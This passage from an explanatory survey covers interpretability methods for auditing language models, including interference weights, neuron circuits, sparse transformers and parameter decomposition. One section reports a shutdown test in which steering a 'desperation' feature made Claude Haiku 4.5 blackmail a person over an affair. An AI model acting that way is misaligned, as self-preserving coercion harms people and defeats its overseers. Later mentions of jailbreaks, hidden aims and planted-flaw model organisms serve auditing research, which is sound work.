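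Most of this map would be noise. Because of superposition, the features' directions overlap, so almost every pair gets some virtual weight, even if the two features are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced this effect in small networks, where they could measure which weights were useful. Discarding small weights isn't enough, because some interference weights are as large as useful ones. In the research model 18L, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games had no clear connection to games. When Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features, a significant share of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

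They therefore adjusted each virtual weight by how often and how strongly the two features are active together. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA(i→j) = V(i→j) × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here a is a feature's activation and E is the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation on each token. Suppose that on four tokens source i has activations of 4, 0, 2 and 0, target j has 1, 0, 1 and 2, and target k has 0, 3, 0 and 0. The virtual weight is 0.5 from i to j and 2.0 from i to k.

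TWERA(i→j) = 0.5 × 1.5 / 1 = 0.75

TWERA(i→k) = 2.0 × 0 / 0.75 = 0

By raw weight, k looks like a more important target than j, even though i and k are never active together. With TWERA, only j remains. For the game feature, ranking by TWERA removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee.

TWERA also has limitations. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two never occur together, so their connection scores zero no matter how important it is. A connection with a very small virtual weight can also rank high just because its two features often occur together. And TWERA covers only direct connections, so it misses any influence that passes through attention heads.

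### Two features that both look green

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers used TWERA to tell similar features apart. They asked a model to name the colour of grass in one word. Two features, A and B, seemed interchangeable, since both responded to text about the colour green, promoted words for green and were active on the same token. Suppressing feature B changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing feature A changed nothing.

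The features they feed into explain the difference. Feature A connects to features for hex codes, the strings such as 6dbe5b that specify colours on web pages. Feature B connects to features for colour names in several languages, and to one that promotes the word "green". If this reading is right, feature A should affect the answer when someone asks for the hex code of green. When the researchers suppressed feature A on this prompt, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

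They then collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one, and its score was

(rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one averages 0.5. When Opus was given only the texts that most activate each feature, it scored 0.457. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes hardly helped (0.446), but adding the downstream features instead lowered the score to 0.381, and using all three lowered it to 0.355. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 would rank the right feature 2.4 on average, compared with 3 by chance.

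Ten groups are a small sample, and even the best score is too poor for an auditor to rely on Opus's first choice. It is more striking that the activating texts revealed so little, since most feature labels are based on them. Patel and colleagues based their labels on these texts and the promoted tokens, roughly the information Opus had when it scored 0.446. Their labels may describe quite well what a feature responds to but still be a poor guide to what it does.

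### A "desperation" feature in a blackmail test

The same Anthropic update applies the method to an audit question. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible has had an extramarital affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers had found several features related to desperation and wanted to know whether any of them could make the model resort to blackmail.

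The desperation features looked similar judging by their activating texts and promoted tokens. Only one had downstream connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others connected to features for discussing it. When the researchers steered the model with that feature, the model resorted to blackmail, but steering with the others had no effect.

Like other steering results, this shows only that the feature can cause blackmail when researchers amplify it, not that it affects what Haiku 4.5 does without steering. In practice, the work helps researchers decide which features to test and monitor first, because an alarm on one of the lookalikes might go off whenever a user wrote about desperation. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and this is a single example.

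### How far this is from a map of a whole model

Virtual weights have worked best on narrow tasks. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, and most of the connections between them made sense without further correction. For example, features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both feed into features that promote numbers ending in 5. They found the connections mostly hard to understand outside such narrow areas.

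In *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried to separate useful weights from interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They could remove a virtual weight and measure whether the model's predictions got better or worse. The largest weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse.

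Written out in full, this tiny model has about 331 million virtual weights. When the researchers removed the 70% with the least effect on the output, the model's prediction error rose by only 0.01 nats, but about 100 million weights remained. A better filter probably wouldn't help much, because nearly half of the weights they sampled improved the predictions slightly on average. They estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, more than the model has parameters. They suspect that a simpler description would require different units from the tokens and features they used.

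Commercial models are far larger. The biggest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which makes hundreds of trillions of possible pairs, too many to test by removing them one at a time. TWERA takes less computation, but an auditor who used it to filter the map might discard something important. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter less for alignment than the connections a model has learned for a purpose, though they are not fully convinced. Interference is also one suspected cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, so an auditor checking whether a model's safeguards withstand attack may need the weights that the filter removes.

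## Building circuits from a model's own neurons

SAEs and transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and they only approximate the model. In 2026, several research groups argued that these learned dictionaries are unnecessary because the neurons in a model's MLP layers already work as units for building circuits. If so, an auditor could trace circuits in the deployed model itself, without training anything first.

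### Why one neuron counts as two units

In GPT-2, each MLP neuron has one set of input weights, and its activation hardly ever falls much below zero. Most recent open models, including Llama and Qwen, use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here a is the neuron's activation, x is the normalised residual stream at one token position, g holds the "gate" weights and u the "up" weights. The neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, where the vector w is the same for every input. SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so g · x largely determines whether the neuron is active. When g · x is large and positive, the sign of u · x determines whether the neuron adds a positive or negative multiple of w.

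Suppose the gate value g · x is 3, which SiLU turns into 2.86. The activation is then 5.7 if u · x is 2 and −5.7 if u · x is −2. With a gate value of −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, so the same two values of u · x give activations of −0.28 and 0.28, and the neuron adds very little.

The texts that make u · x strongly positive can be unrelated to those that make it strongly negative, and the neuron pushes the model in opposite directions in the two cases. Researchers therefore describe the two signs, called the neuron's poles, separately. An auditor who read only the texts with the highest activations would miss what the neuron does at its negative pole.

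### Attributing an answer to neurons

Before they built ADAG, Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons work as well as SAE features as the parts of a circuit. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the subject-verb agreement task from Marks and colleagues' study, in which the model should prefer "have" to "has" after a prompt such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find a circuit and 40 more to test it.

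Marks and colleagues compared SAE features with the individual numbers in the MLP layer's output. Each of those numbers is a sum over many neurons, and no nonlinear function acts on it separately, so there is little reason to expect a single number to represent a concept. Inside the layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons. Arora and colleagues built circuits from these neurons that were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the layer's output.

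Neurons still lagged slightly behind SAE features until the researchers also changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. Their new method, RelP, uses the same formula as Marks and colleagues, multiplying the change in a neuron's activation between the two prompts by the sensitivity of the verb preference to that neuron. But RelP calculates the sensitivity in a simplified version of the model, which fixes the attention weights, the normalisation denominators and the sigmoid factor in each SiLU at their values on the prompt. Where the gate and up values multiply each other, RelP halves the sensitivity to each, because otherwise the product would be counted twice. RelP takes one backward pass, while the method it replaced took ten.

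The simplified model resembles the local replacement model behind an attribution graph, but it has no transcoders and therefore no error terms. The researchers used it only to choose neurons. To test a circuit, they returned to the original model, set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained. They then ablated only the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared.

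About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, matching SAE features. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at every token position. Neurons also did well when the researchers found the circuit without the second prompt of each pair, which matters for audits because an auditor often has no matched prompt. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues had compared their CLTs only with neurons selected by how active they were, not by tracing.

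The task is narrow, though. The test leaves the attention heads running, and the model only has to choose between two verb forms. Two hundred neurons are enough for that choice but could not generate the whole sentence.

### The capital of Texas in Llama

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. After they excluded 12 neurons by hand, their method found 257 that contributed substantially to the answer. They used existing, automatically generated descriptions of neurons to pick out 23 and sort them into six groups that matched those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top prediction. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states.

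One neuron in layer 23 mattered in many of the 50 similar questions the researchers wrote. Its negative activations are described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Scaling this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. Single units of any kind rarely have such a clear effect.

But the researchers knew which groups to look for, and their 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit. Some of the neurons' descriptions alone would not have suggested the groups. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un", and one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. An auditor studying an unfamiliar behaviour would have no earlier result to guide the choice of groups.

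### A second look at an image model

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues much more broadly that researchers gave up on neurons because they misread their first evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network that Cammarata had helped to study at OpenAI. Its most famous neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

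In the other well-known example, a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata and a colleague had thought the network was storing the car feature in unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. When Cammarata re-examined the circuit, it turned out that no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

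The original researchers could make sense of hardly any neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames the network's architecture, which overloaded the late layers, and the poor tools of the time. After retraining the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, Cammarata judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in the smaller versions, and these kinds were split among different neurons in the larger ones. Under the superposition hypothesis, one would instead expect a small network to combine unrelated things in a single neuron.

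This is good evidence that architecture affects how readable neurons are, but it does not show that neurons are good units of analysis in general. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of the original network. The SAEs revealed curve detectors that researchers had not found among the neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features. An overload in the late layers does not obviously explain these early-layer results. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an even older image network, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on principal components were more complete and more interpretable.

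### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from one function to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its first and last functions were unrelated. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and tracked the least readable neurons. They too took on related functions rather than random ones.

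If a network combines concepts in a neuron arbitrarily, an auditor who knows that the neuron responds to recipes has learned nothing about its other functions. If those functions grew out of one another, knowing one at least narrows the search for the rest, although few people would guess home repairs from "iy" without help.

Evidence against superposition in neurons is not evidence against it elsewhere in the model. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one of several possible explanations for it, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models probably do store features in superposition in the residual stream, where space is much scarcer, but that doing so in the neurons as well would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, an auditor could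 read neurons one by one but would still need another way to read the residual stream that connects them.

### Ninety per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. By this estimate, about 90% of the poles mainly do one thing, though many also respond to a few closely connected things. Around 7% combine two related jobs, and the other 2–4% remain unexplained. The essay reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

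The new figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including weak activations makes it look less specific. Some of the neuron's other activations seemed unrelated only because Cammarata's tool checked earlier words and missed that the next word was "boat". In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons showed no arbitrary mixture in their strong activations. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against treating any single score as precise.

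According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told *MIT Technology Review* that the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture of interpretability.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

Three weeks after that article, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small MLP networks, called experts. The researchers named three results that would have counted against neurons: individual neurons have no identifiable role, they respond to too many different things for a short description, or no description is precise enough to predict when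 they are active.

Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on every forward pass raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

To find a neuron's roles, the researchers traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouped cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some really were polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "Tornado". Judging a neuron by its connections should make its label more useful to an auditor, since Anthropic's lookalike features for green differed mainly in what they fed into.

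AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each one. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in three ways:

- Given only the description, a language model predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It also predicted the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron is strongly active. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions, and putting these simulated activations in its place recovered 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired.
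- It wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because random text seldom mentions anything close to a neuron's subject. An auditor would care more about near misses, such as whether a neuron for planning an attack also activates on news reports of attacks. The second test is more informative because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses. But it covers only strong activations, and more than a quarter of the repairable damage remained. The third test shows that a description can identify something that drives the neuron, but not that it covers everything the neuron does.

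### Reading what a neuron adds

A neuron can look polysemantic from the texts that activate it but have a simple effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found such a neuron in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It is active when the model is asked about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it always adds the opposite of w. An existing automatic description, based on the texts that activate the neuron, does not mention John.

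Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, read each neuron's contribution with the J-lens, a tool for translating a model's activations into words that a later section explains. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This figure can't be compared with Cammarata's 90%, because it counts cases instead of neurons. A neuron could add one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another without ever adding both together. The John neuron would also count as adding a single concept, although the two Johns are unrelated.

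They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers an old objection to using neurons, that each layer might encode meaning differently, so an auditor would have to learn to read each layer separately.

A third objection was that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so an auditor could still interpret them. Testing a suspicion about a fact would be harder, because switching off any one neuron would often leave the answer unchanged. GPT-2's name-mover heads posed a similar problem because they had backups.

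### How many neurons one prediction needs

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model, and a group posting on the forum LessWrong tested whether it holds for others. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the same 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token. Larger models could do without a larger share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share they had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models also have far more neurons, so the number they had to keep went up:

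| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also found that the Qwen model Goodfire tested is less sparse than the headline figure suggests. In each layer, Goodfire had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token, but had left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit.

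Some of the apparent specificity may come from how a mixture-of-experts model sorts tokens. If an expert receives only similar tokens, its neurons will seem specific when researchers measure them only on those tokens. In two such models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as specific as the model's own sorting did. The group had not yet repeated this check on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

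These counts are consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons. To choose between "have" and "has", a circuit needs only the neurons that differ between a singular and a plural subject, and average activations can stand in for the rest. To predict ordinary text almost as well as before, the model needs grammar, facts and a sense of the topic all at once. An auditor can therefore get a fairly small circuit by asking one narrow question, but explaining everything behind a single token of a 27-billion-parameter model would mean considering hundreds of thousands of neurons.

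### From readable neurons to readable circuits

According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, thinks Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton puts the share of the best models' internal workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Hilton could be right even if 90% of neurons have one main job, because Cammarata's figure is about what individual neurons respond to. To explain how a model works, researchers also have to know how the neurons act together, and they can't learn that from a list of good labels. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

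The evidence on combinations of neurons is much less encouraging than the evidence on single neurons. Arora and colleagues also looked for the connections within their agreement circuits. They started with the 1,000 most important neurons, which can have up to half a million connections on one sentence. They needed about 100,000 of those connections to keep just over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. That is too many for anyone to read, although a person could read 200 neuron labels in an afternoon. They wrote that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for people to interpret easily.

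They built ADAG partly for this reason, but its labels for the leftover-pills jailbreak were misleading, which shows that grouping neurons does not make their effects obvious. The description of each neuron in a group may correctly identify what activates it, but the neuron's effect depends on which later neurons it excites or inhibits.

Neurons are also only part of a transformer. RelP fixes the attention patterns, as a standard attribution graph does, so switching from transcoder features to neurons does not show why a head attended to one word rather than another.

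Readable parts also do not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues found many rival circuits in their tiny XOR network, and those circuits were made of neurons. Using neurons does remove one source of error, because the units belong to the model and an auditor can intervene on them directly. But the auditor still has to show that the model uses the proposed steps.

Another difficulty is that most of these results describe ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalled that people originally wanted to interpret models to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on typical web pages may fail on a scrambled jailbreak, where CLTs already do badly. The weak activations that Goodfire removed with little increase in average loss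 could also matter more on such prompts, because a behaviour that appears once in a million prompts hardly affects an average.

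## Training or decomposing the weights so that circuits can be read

Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to explain a choice between two verb forms. In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models in which almost all weights are zero. Other researchers split an existing model's weights into components. The model should need only a few of these components for any one prediction.

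### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream (the individual numbers in its vector), which limits how widely the model can spread a concept.

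The team then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they trained an on/off switch for every node in the model. A node is a single neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value vector, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. The training penalised mistakes on the task and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that were off stayed at their average value over ordinary training text. The team looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

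In one task the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is one nonzero weight. It works in two steps:

- In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive after any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value a single one.

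The quotation circuit still does its task almost perfectly when every other node is held at its average value. More generally, removing only the nodes of a task's circuit from the full model made performance on that task collapse. The central parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text.

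The circuit for closing nested lists allowed a stronger test because it predicted mistakes not yet observed. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. The average falls as a list gets longer, so the model should close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment caused the opposite mistake. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, though possibly through a different mechanism, so studying a readable model can help an auditor find weaknesses in ordinary ones.

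### Smaller circuits, at a high price

The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller across the tasks than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained on their own, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

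But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They also could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a limit. Even at this size, the team needed about a day to interpret each of three circuits by hand, and it had picked those three because they looked simple.

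### Bridges to an existing model

To study a model already in use, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected the two with bridges before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. The training loss penalises translation errors. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, which begin in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other.

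The researchers gave two four-layer models, one sparse and one dense, a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel to the value it has for a single quotation mark, translated the change through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a single closing quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

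Like other steering results, these do not show that the dense model normally computes its answer through the same steps, and the team calls them preliminary.

### Readable circuits that the model does not use

Even a circuit found in a sparse model can be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories, and sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. Drori then tested a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took only about 10 nodes, which is some reassurance. But the model had never learned the nonsense rule, and the pruning procedure had assembled the circuit from parts that the model already had.

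Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the other gender's pronoun. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences, so it could not have relied on the shortcut.

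Drori switched nodes off by setting their activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their average values. Using zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects in hindsight that using averages would have been more faithful to the model. With averages, the circuit for the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Drori blames the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training itself is worthwhile.

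One commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen the same problem there. In a large network, someone free to switch off any set of nodes can pick nodes that matter but whose effects cancel out. If one node adds 3 to an answer's score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant, although removing either one alone would change it. The commenter's remedy is to switch off subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, chosen at random or deliberately to disrupt the answer, and to call the nodes irrelevant only if the answer stays the same.

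### Writing the weights as a sum of components

Parameter decomposition aims to write a model's weights as a sum of simple components, few of which matter on any given input. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, used gradients to estimate each component's importance, ran the model with only the most important components, and trained them to reproduce the original model's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used random ablations instead. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) added ablations chosen to be harmful and called the resulting method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

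VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each component c reads one direction, v, of the matrix's input and writes one direction, u, to its output. Δ is whatever the components leave over, so the parts always add up to the real weights. A second network estimates how much the model needs each component at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then replaces the matrix with

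W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ, where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

If g is 1, the component has to stay fully on. If g is 0, training may turn it off, leave it on or choose anything in between, and the model's output should not change. The remainder Δ always counts as unneeded. VPD minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

- the change in the model's output when training picks the values of m at random
- the same change when training searches for the values that do the most damage
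- the number of components the model needs per token
- a penalty on components that the model needs on many tokens
- the size of Δ

Requiring that any combination of unneeded components be removable rules out decompositions that memorise particular inputs. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged can sensibly be decomposed into one component for each number, and the input (1, 1) needs both. Another decomposition could add a third component that maps (1, 1) to (1, 1) by itself, and mark only that one as needed. The output is right when everything else is off, but it becomes (2, 2) when the first two components are back on and Δ is off, so this decomposition fails the requirement. The transcoder in Olah's toy model could use a similar memorised feature because its training did not penalise it.

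The penalty on frequent use addresses a different failure, in which one component represents several circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues explain this with an artificial network whose mechanisms are known. The network has 64 small circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide, and only one circuit is active at a time. A correct decomposition has 64 components, one for each circuit. But the circuits fall into groups of eight that share their source or target neurons, and the sum of each group still has the form u vᵀ. One component can therefore represent all eight circuits in a group without raising the number of components needed per token.

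If the model fully needs a component on n tokens of a batch, the frequency penalty for that component is n × log₂(1 + n). A component that does two jobs, on three tokens each, has a penalty of 6 × log₂ 7, or about 16.8. Splitting it into two components, one for each job, lowers the total penalty to 2 × 3 × log₂ 4, or 12. This is an argument about the loss, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not report running VPD on that network. They do report that parameter decomposition has recovered known mechanisms in other toy models, including mechanisms in superposition and ones that do not line up with single neurons, heads or layers.

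### A whole language model of 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to every attention and MLP matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Only about 10,000 of the 38,912 components they allowed had any effect, and the model needed an average of 205 per token. Allowing more components left the number in use almost unchanged, whereas larger transcoder dictionaries kept filling with narrower features.

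With only the needed components switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the level it had reached after about 12% of its training. A search for harmful ablations did more damage. The divergence between the original and altered predictions (0 would mean no difference) was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded components matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should survive every such search, since an adversary can exploit random noise in barely active circuits, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

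VPD also applies to attention, which standard attribution graphs leave out. Many heads in this model attend to the preceding token. The researchers traced much of this behavior to one query component and one key component. Each is spread over several heads in the same layer, so studying the heads one at a time would have shown only parts of the mechanism. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

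For the prompt "The princess lost", the full model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. The team drew two graphs of the components behind this prediction. They chose the components in one graph to preserve the prediction under harmful ablations, while those in the other only had to preserve it when everything else was turned off.

| Graph | Everything else off | Random ablations | Harmful ablations |
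|---|---|---|---|
| 150 components | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 components | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The small graph is easy to read. One path carries female gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other recognises the verb and promotes pronouns. Both paths also appear in the large graph. The small graph still gives "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". However, it leaves out the parts of the model that suppress other answers, and its predictions are more confident than the full model's. The researchers did not try to explain all 150 components.

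### Larger models, one matrix at a time

In a forum post introducing the work in May 2026, the VPD team wrote that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. In September, another group tested parameter decomposition on a single matrix in each of three models, with less encouraging results (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026, *Weights Read and Write Features*). A language model judge saw four texts that activated one component and one text that activated a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. For VPD's components in Gemma-2-2B, it chose correctly 20% of the time, the same as random guessing.

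The paper's own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), scored 62%. It ties each weight component to a feature of the activations, much like an SAE feature, and switches the component on only when that feature is active. It also trains the components on a local target, which is to reproduce the weight matrix's output, whereas VPD evaluates its components by the model's final output, many layers later. Adding the local target to VPD helped, but ASPD still did better.

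The largest model Cao and colleagues used was Qwen-3-8B, but they decomposed only one of its roughly 250 attention and MLP matrices. The largest model anyone in this line of work has fully decomposed is still the one with 67 million parameters. ASPD also omits VPD's ablation losses, because they had mixed or harmful effects in its tests. VPD uses those losses to guard against memorised shortcuts, so a readable ASPD component needs separate evidence that the model uses it.

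### The readable model and the model in use

An auditor can read cleaner circuits in a sparse model than in any decomposition so far, but the sparse model is a different model from the original. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* starts from the trained model and makes only its attention sparse. In GPT-2, the circuits before and after this extra training overlapped by only about 40–50%.

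VPD's components add up to the deployed weights, so an auditor can remove or edit them in the model itself. Bushnaq and colleagues changed one component's output, and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They had chosen an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects. The edit is still useful evidence about the component, because they predicted its effect from their reading of the weights.

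Both teams suggest saving computing power by covering a narrower range of text. Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model only on text that involves a behaviour such as deception or refusal, and Bushnaq and colleagues propose decomposing a model only for a chosen set of texts. Either approach could suit an auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour and has examples of it. If the model has a hidden aim, a decomposition fitted to the wrong text could miss the components responsible.

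## Auditing games with planted hidden behaviour

Researchers can score an audit method only on a model whose flaws they already know. They therefore train a model organism, a model with a deliberate flaw, and ask auditors who have not been told about the flaw to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran this kind of auditing game with four teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025).

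### A model trained to please its grader

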